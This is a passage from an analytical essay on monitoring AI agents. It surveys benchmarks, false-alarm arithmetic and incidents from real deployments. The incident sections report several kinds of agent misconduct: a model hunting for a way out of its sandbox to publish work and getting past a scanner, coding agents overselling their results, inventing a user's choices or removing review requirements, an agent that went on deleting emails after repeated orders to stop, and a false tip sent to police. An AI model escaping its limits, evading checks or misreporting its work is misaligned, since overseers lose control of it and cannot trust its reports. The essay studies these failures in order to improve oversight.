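- *Steps that matter only in combination.* Exaggerated claims about a product, a misleading advertisement and a plan to reach consumers are more serious together than apart.

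The office agent could run into all three. It might read tulip-44 at step 2 and write "our reference is tulip-44" at step 900. A monitor with a running summary would have to keep that detail through the 897 steps in between, with no indication that it will matter.

TRACE avoids this by waiting until the trajectory is complete. One model then condenses the trajectory into 16 vectors, and another reads them alongside the original record. Hong and colleagues used safety labels from existing benchmarks to compare TRACE with MAGE, a monitor that updates a fixed-size text memory as the agent works. With both running on Qwen3-8B, TRACE was 91.6% accurate on one benchmark, against 83.1% for MAGE, but was only slightly ahead on two others (92.1% against 90.9%, and 93.4% against 92.6%).

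The gap between TRACE and MAGE widened as the surrounding text grew from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words. TRACE's safety score fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. This supports the idea that a running summary loses evidence. But TRACE selects what is important using the complete run, which a monitor working alongside the agent can't do. The comparison also leaves out false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how many safe runs a reviewer would have to check.

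### Finding the trajectory and finding the step

To repair an agent, a developer usually needs to know where in a trajectory it went wrong, not just that it did. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monitors could both detect and locate failures that involved no attacker. The dataset has 596 trajectories, averaging 24 steps. Sixty are reconstructions of patterns found in audits of office agents, and the rest are synthetic.

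For the synthetic part, a language model wrote safe trajectories and then inserted one to three errors, such as an agent reporting that it had sent an email after the email tool returned a failure. Three people checked each of 1,147 candidates, and only those that all three accepted went into the dataset.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 350 of the 400 unsafe synthetic trajectories and wrongly flagged 33 of the 136 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 24%. It was much worse at locating the errors, finding 59% of the risky steps, and about 60% of the steps it named were correct. An answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the error. That margin covers 7 of the 24 steps in an average trajectory, so a random guess would hit a given error up to 29% of the time.

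The model's F1 score was 59 for locating errors and 46 when it also had to classify them into five kinds. People scored 90 and 82 on the same tasks. They had trained alongside the annotators, which probably helped them apply the same standards.

Diagnosis was difficult on ATBench too. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe trajectories but also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. When asked to classify how the agent had failed, it chose the correct category out of 14 only 13.5% of the time. Some categories overlap, and human annotators agreed on the right one only 67% of the time, so part of the low score reflects unclear labels. ATBench doesn't label individual steps, so it can't measure whether a monitor finds the right step.

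Filters designed for chat messages are poor substitutes for either kind of monitor. ShieldGemma-9B caught 1 of HINTBench's 400 unsafe synthetic trajectories. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, found one reason. They tested three filters on pairs of trajectories that differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. None of the filters could pick out the unsafe member of each pair better than chance. A simple calculation on the filters' internal activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, which shows that the activations contained information about the difference that the filters' answers did not reflect. When Jiao and Anderson instead changed the description of a tool that the agent never called, the calculation fell to near chance, as it should.

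The errors in HINTBench occur at specific steps because a model inserted them there, but the club treasurer's conduct has no single step that a monitor could flag as the error.

### Stopping the agent in time

Wang and colleagues also cut each unsafe trajectory off immediately after its first risky action and mixed the results with 400 partial records from safe trajectories. Here is how Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on the two versions, calculated from the published scores:

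| Record | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 350 of 400 (88%) | 33 of 136 (24%) |
| Cut off after the first risky action | 161 of 400 (40%) | 26 of 400 (7%) |

The complete and partial records both included the risky action and everything before it. Both rates fell on the partial records, so part of the change was a higher threshold for flagging unfinished runs. But the monitor also became worse at telling the two groups apart. The complete records contained more evidence, including the consequences of the first error and often a second or third error. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the partial records but caught only 180 of the 400.

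A monitor can also act too soon. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures when monitors act, using 1,139 trajectories written by DeepSeek-R1 in which an agent puts speed before safety and runs into a hazard. GPT-4o marked two turns in each trajectory. The first is the earliest sign of danger, such as a notice that some files are critical assets. The second is the trigger, after which the harm would be irreversible, such as a command to delete those files without confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same trajectories separately, and fixed rules settled disagreements between the two models. People who checked the labels agreed with 90.4% of them.

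A well-timed monitor stops the agent after the first sign has appeared but before the trigger, and correctly identifies the risk:

| Monitor | Well timed and correct | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.7% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 28.2% | 46.6% | 0.4% |

The remaining cases fell short in ways other than timing, for example because the model named the wrong risk. GPT-4o's lead deserves some caution because GPT-4o also made the first set of labels. Every trajectory contains a hazard, so the test has no ordinary false-alarm rate, and the early stops are the nearest equivalent.

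Sun and colleagues suspected that certain words were making the monitors stop too early. They replaced terms such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and ran the test again. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's roughly 730 early stops, 115 moved into the correct window, compared with only 27 for QwQ-32B, which had stopped early almost as often. For Gemini, at least, alarming words had caused some of the early stops, and the model could recognize the danger without them.

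Training involves the same trade-off. In one experiment, the TRACES team labelled every part of an unsafe trajectory as unsafe, including its harmless beginning. The resulting monitor warned before the end in 87% of unsafe trajectories, but only 57% of its early warnings were correct. When the team gave early steps less weight, the monitor warned before the end in 41% of unsafe trajectories, and 76% of its early warnings were correct.

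### The cost of judging every step

Suppose a monitor judges each step separately and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a harmless trajectory of 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, about 63% of harmless 1,000-step trajectories would set off an alarm. At that rate, if one trajectory in a thousand is harmful and the monitor catches every one, reviewers would face about 630 false alarms for each real case. To reduce the 63% to 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 100,000.

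False alarms tend to cluster. A monitor that flags one unusual command may raise twenty alarms in a job that uses the command repeatedly and none in the next job. If false alarms averaged one per harmless trajectory and were independent, about 63% of those trajectories would contain at least one. Clustering lowers that share without changing the average.

A second check on each alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. If a more careful judge wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate falls to 0.005% per step, and only about 5% of harmless trajectories produce a confirmed alarm. However, the combined system misses any real violation that the second judge dismisses.

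Judging every step also takes time. Dhodapkar and Pishori's judge took about 0.6 seconds per step, or nearly ten minutes for 1,000 steps, while SafetyDrift's lookup took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. A judge that reread the full history at each of 1,000 steps would process 500,500 steps' worth of text (1 + 2 + ... + 1,000), compared with 1,000 for a single reading at the end. Storing earlier results can avoid some of this repetition.

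### Enforcing written rules

Some violations can be detected without judging how suspicious a record looks. Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), enforces rules about the order of tool calls while an agent works. In one test, a customer asks to return a camera, and an agent under a different safeguard looks up her order before checking who she is. Agent-C's rule allows the lookup only after a successful identity check that matches the order's owner.

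As the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record and uses a logic solver to test whether the rule would still hold. If it wouldn't, the model has to write a different call. Such rules are safety properties in the formal sense, which Schneider proved a monitor can enforce.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline:

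| Model | Followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed the task, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% and 100% | 71.8% and 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% and 100% | 66.1% and 70.6% |

Agent-C guarantees compliance by design, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software works. The more informative result is that the agents didn't become less useful. A task counted as complete only if the agent also obeyed the policy, which may explain part of the improvement. The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written.

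One of those rules requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The agent's history may not show how the customer paid, so Agent-C looks it up in the shop's database, which a monitor with only a log can't do.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, show how much difference such gaps make. They wrote five general rules in temporal logic and checked them against recorded runs without running any agent. One rule allows an agent to delete something only after an approval. The harmful runs and the labels came from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, a run counts as a successful attack if the agent carried out an instruction that someone had planted in its data.

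The rules caught 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of 483 harmful sequences in STAC. They also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs (29.3%). STAC has no harmless runs to test. In AgentDojo, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52% of the attacks, typically by one call, and at that call in 18%. The rules raised no alarm in the other 30%.

The false alarms occur because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals. A rule against deleting without approval therefore flags every deletion, and a list of risky actions would have given the same results. In the banking tasks, where moving money is routine, the rules caught 97.4% of the attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the ordinary runs.

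In one STAC case, the record contains enough information for the monitor to judge the agent's actions correctly. The agent searches a database, reads an entry, obtains confirmation and then deletes the entry, and the monitor raises no alarm. Kekatos and colleagues also found that rules using more detail, such as where an agent got the name of the person it was paying, better separated attacks from ordinary work. They conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the record contains as on the language of the rules, and they propose twelve pieces of information that agent logs should include.

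Translating a log into events can introduce errors. An early version of the monitor treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it found approvals in the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Synthetic records and borrowed labels

Most of these trajectories are synthetic, and models supplied many of the labels, so a monitor can score well by learning patterns specific to whatever produced the data. Jiao and Anderson's results suggest that this happens. Their monitor, TACIT, uses the internal states of a separate model that processes the agent's record. After training on parts of six benchmarks, it averaged an F1 score of 86.2 on the remaining parts, compared with 62.3 for the best existing filter. When they tested it on each benchmark after leaving that benchmark out of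 training, its average fell to 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the filter. On ATBench, TACIT's score dropped from 94.5 to 58.7.

Training on synthetic trajectories can still improve a monitor's performance on real ones. ATBench reports that training a small model on another 2,000 trajectories from the paper's generator raised the model's accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark the paper describes as built from real agent records, from 81.0% to 87.6%. However, a monitor's score on synthetic trajectories is a poor estimate of how well it will do on real ones.

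Human checking also introduces bias. HINTBench discarded every trajectory on which its three reviewers disagreed. This made the labels more reliable but removed the borderline cases, where a monitor's judgement would matter most. Its 60 reconstructed trajectories are closer to real work, but Wang and colleagues consider them too few for a stable ranking of models.

All the tests except those of Agent-C also replay fixed records, so they can't show whether an agent would recover after an interruption or simply try another route. Monitors may also perform differently on newer agents, since UK AI Security Institute tests reported by Taylor and colleagues suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor.

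The trajectories are also short, averaging about eight steps in SafetyDrift, nine turns in ATBench and 24 steps in HINTBench. This leaves little room to show an agent gathering one extra permission a week. And because each trajectory is labeled separately, none of these datasets could test whether a monitor would notice a pattern across trajectories, such as a scheduling assistant that offers Tuesday only when its user has a job interview.

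## What records from real use show

Records of real work are harder to judge than test trajectories because they have no labels. But some cover hours or days, and the actions in them reached real people and computer systems.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw behaviour that its existing tests had missed, and it published an account in July.

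When earlier models reached the limits of their *sandbox*, the closed environment a model runs in, they usually stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes it looked for a way out of the sandbox.

In an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a real improvement to the training method. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's own instructions ask for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then uploading its work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

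OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Publishing a training trick did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it, just as it couldn't have undone the publication of a password.

In another case, the model was asked to solve a problem and found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to get them from the servers behind the evaluation. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model got past the scanner in several more steps. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

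### Steps that broke the rules openly

The case only partly supports that lesson, because several of the steps were plainly forbidden. A reviewer who knew the instruction about Slack and saw the upload to GitHub could have recognized the violation without other evidence. Spending an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox was also unacceptable, regardless of what came before or after.

In the second case, a check on a single action did stop the first attempt. The model also wrote, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone who read one of those comments would have had a clear warning.

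The scanner missed the later steps, which made sense only in combination. It had no record of the blocked attempt, which would have given it good reason to stop them. The club treasurer is harder to catch because nobody ever blocks her and she never writes down a plan.

### The pause and the return to limited use

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in later use.
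- It trained the model to remember instructions, after finding that its models got worse at this over long runs. The retrained model kept to its instructions for longer.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.
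- It gave users a better view of long sessions and of the monitor's interventions.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one of the misses, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and started exploring other machines assigned to its user. It also tried, without a good reason, to enter machines that belonged to other employees, but failed. In another, it tried to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out.

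"Low severity" fairly describes the damage in these cases but is less convincing for the conduct, because the model would have entered its colleagues' machines if something had not blocked it.

OpenAI published no counts of runs, catches or false alarms. The replays didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model acts partly at random and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. Replaying known failures also can't show how well the monitor would detect new kinds of failure.

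OpenAI then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks. During that time, it also adjusted them to interrupt harmless work less often.

### The dispute over monitoring

OpenAI presents the episode as an argument for *iterative deployment*, which means giving a few people access, watching closely, and using what goes wrong to improve the tests and safeguards before expanding access. OpenAI argues that test conditions never fully match real use, so no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. Santos-Grueiro's argument about finite tests leads to the same conclusion, and in this episode limited use revealed a problem that the existing tests had missed. The approach depends on the first failures being visible and small enough to recover from.

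Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praises OpenAI for pausing the model and describing the problems openly. But he objects that the changes mostly catch the model's attempts without addressing why it makes them, which is that it puts finishing the task ahead of following its instructions. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence around a plausibly aligned model, but not as a lasting way to contain one that keeps looking for ways out, because later models will be better at finding them. He says developers are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch the latest gap after each incident.

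Mowshowitz also doubts that forgetting instructions was the real problem. The scanner case supports him, since a model that had forgotten a restriction wouldn't write that it was getting around it. Forgetting might explain why the other result went to GitHub instead of Slack, but it doesn't explain why the model spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox. However, OpenAI gave the memory training as one example of its work on the model's behaviour, so other changes may have addressed the motive more directly.

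The published results can't settle this, because they describe what the safeguards caught and not how often the model still tried. If 5 attempts a month get past the monitor, the model might be making 10 attempts a month or 100. The damage could be the same this month, but a model that makes 100 attempts would be far more dangerous if it or its successor learned to avoid the monitor.

Mowshowitz also points out that the known escapes are largely ones in which the model announced its success, for instance by publishing its work. If a model escaped for a reason it concealed, the incident might never appear in an account like OpenAI's.

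He is less persuasive about what OpenAI should have done instead. He suggests that the right response to frequent incidents might be to abandon the training run and start again, but concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonable demand. It is also unclear whether a second run would produce a model with better motives.

### False reports and skipped reviews in coding sessions

OpenAI's account doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Selena Zhang and colleagues at Transluce (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, tried to measure something similar in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from the coding agents that Transluce, an AI research organisation, uses in its own work. The team looked for two kinds of conduct:

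- *Overselling* means giving the user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence in the record supports.
- *Monitor evasion* means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission.

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions by following a written procedure. To check for overselling, it listed the agent's claims about what the agent had done or verified, then looked for evidence of each one in the record. A claim counted against the agent if the record contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have verified something it had never checked.

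For monitor evasion, the judge looked for a check that applied to the work, an action that weakened that check, and any sign that the user had knowingly allowed this. "Just get it done" didn't count as permission. A violation of either kind still counted even if it was corrected later.

The judge called a case severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the strongest argument for the agent in each severe case and decided whether to overturn the verdict.

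| Source of the sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. With both sources combined, each rate is about 1.1%. All these figures are far below the 19.2% of runs in which agents exceeded their authority in simulated tasks designed to tempt them.

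The rates for monitor evasion are especially hard to generalise. A single SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for the agents to break, and all the other users accounted for roughly 50. Many sessions also had no check to evade. If only half of the SWE-chat sessions had one, the rate among those sessions would be 3.8%, compared with 1.9% across all sessions. A company with strict review rules might therefore see a rate above 1.9%, because its agents have more rules to break.

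### Comparing the summary with the work

The judge for overselling needed both the agent's summary and the record of its work. In one session, an agent reported that all 256 tests had passed, and the record contained a test run with that result. Another agent could write the same sentence without running any tests. The record alone isn't enough either, since an agent that skips the tests but says so hasn't oversold anything.

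In one severe case, a user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer all sixteen times. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file for other agents to rely on, and summarized the decisions for the user. The file would have looked like an ordinary planning document to anyone who hadn't seen the empty answers. The user noticed the problem only because nobody had asked them anything.

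In another case, an agent had written changes that needed someone's approval before they could enter the main version of the code. It removed the approval requirement, added its changes and then restored the requirement. Anyone who inspected the settings afterwards would have found the requirement in place. A monitor that knew the rule could have caught the agent when it removed the requirement.

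Omissions were harder to judge, since the judge had to check the entire transcript to establish, for example, that an agent had never started a required review. The judge in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* was also instructed to resolve doubts about severity in the agent's favour. The second model reviewed only the severe verdicts, so it could remove false accusations but couldn't find cases that the first judge had missed. The true rates may therefore be higher. Some users may not have minded, though. One agent repeatedly overrode the protection on the main code, and its user simply asked for more changes.

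The agents' reasoning suggests that many severe cases of evasion came from eagerness to finish. They often described skipping a check as "pragmatic", especially when they considered a change small. One agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a particular review process, then decided the fix was too minor to need it. Mowshowitz sees the same ordering of priorities in OpenAI's model, though these agents were less persistent.

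### Conversations that weaken a user's judgement

An AI system can also gain influence over someone without gaining access to anything. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The lead authors work at Anthropic. The paper considers a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values.

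A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. It has three categories:

| Category | What the conversation might do | A severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Give the user false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | Replace the user's moral judgement | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance |
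| Action distortion | Take over the user's personal decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two categories were rarer, each appearing in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some users had already adopted distorted beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018%).

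These are low rates for a very large number of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

Many of the patterns developed over a long exchange. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and advice on when to send them. Drafting one such message is ordinary help, so the pattern is visible only across the whole conversation. These conversations ran to 50 or 100 exchanges or more, and the users kept returning for the next line without learning to write their own.

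Other cases were easier to recognise. When users claimed to be victims of organised surveillance, Claude sometimes replied with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". A reviewer could object to a single reply like this, although the users' stories usually became more elaborate over 30 to 50 exchanges. Reality distortion most often occurred through Claude agreeing with what the user already believed. This fits Chandra and colleagues' model of flattery, in which a chatbot can mislead someone without inventing anything.

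Privacy restrictions prevented Sharma and colleagues from following users from one conversation to the next. Someone who opened a new conversation every day to ask for one message might look like an ordinary user each time. Sharma and colleagues expect repeated episodes to compound, but they can't test this with their data.

For the same reason, they consider their figures for actual disempowerment a likely lower bound, since people who regret taking the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. False positives could instead make the figures too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened the conversations and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them on a four-level scale. In a check, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a loose standard for such a rare category, because it counts a "moderate" case that Opus rated "severe" as agreement. If Opus wrongly rated 0.05% of all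 conversations as severe reality distortion, about two-thirds of the cases with that rating would be errors.

Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations on which users had left feedback. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training on such ratings could therefore encourage the behaviour, much as training on immediate feedback led Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot to please customers with false claims. These conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of users leaving feedback may have changed.

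### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email inbox. In a message reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she gave permission. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which a summary replaces older parts of the record. Yue believes her instruction was lost in the process.

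An OpenClaw agent began working through the old emails of Meta's safety director. Within about three minutes, she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters, but it continued. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had to shut it down from the computer running it. The database says that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted a large part of the inbox.

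Losing the instruction would explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it ignored three later messages. Yue wasn't sure of the whole cause. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

A judge that saw only a command to delete an old email would have had no grounds to flag it. But a rule requiring approval for every deletion would have stopped the agent at the first one, if the email account, rather than the agent, enforced it. Such a rule also interrupts people who do want their old emails deleted.

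A monitor that read the agent's own context after compaction might not have seen Yue's instruction either, so it would have needed a separate copy of what she had said. Her later messages would have been easier to check, because any deletion after "stop" was a violation that a monitor could have recognised from two log entries.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but it didn't name the organisations, and it left out details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

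The table shows how much a check on a single action would have helped. The second and third columns are inferences from Anthropic's brief descriptions.

| What Claude did | Could one action reveal it? | What else a reviewer might need |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Usually | Whether the server was part of an authorised test |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Often | What the user had asked for |
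| Worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee | Sometimes | The restriction it had met earlier |
| Got around the limits of its own tool for reading web pages | Sometimes | The tool's limits and the page it was trying to reach |

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the fields for a name and contact details blank. The police date the tip to 18 July, according to Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026). Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

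A monitor on Anthropic's side could have rejected this message without any history, because a language model can't have seen anyone near a crime scene. But the message reached the police anonymously, and nothing in its wording showed that it came from an AI model.

In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This prevents a repeat during those tests without requiring anyone to judge Claude's actions. Customers who use an agent for work on the web don't have this option.

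### From incidents to rates

Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI's rule that a model should treat side effects as real would have offered little protection here, because the rule has an exception for when someone explicitly says otherwise.

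The rate of these incidents depends heavily on what investigators count. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while preparing records for an outside organisation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

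Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is reassuring only if the models could have caused a similar incident in most of those transcripts, and in many of them they probably had no internet access. A useful rate would count only the runs in which an agent could have caused such an incident, but Anthropic's first list of those runs was incomplete.

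Having Claude review Claude's transcripts is also a weakness, because a model may overlook the same things in another model that it would overlook in itself. Transluce partly addresses this by having a second company's model check severe verdicts. People can't read 9.2 million transcripts, so they have to rely on a model for most of the reviewing and check a sample themselves.

Companies also choose which incidents to publish, and they can publish only what they have noticed. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will probably find more to report than one that searches a few thousand, even if its models behave better. Failures that leave visible traces, like a public upload or an emptied inbox, are more likely to be noticed than an agent keeping a copy of a key.

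The two studies that report rates assessed each session or conversation separately, so neither could detect behavior that builds up across several of them.
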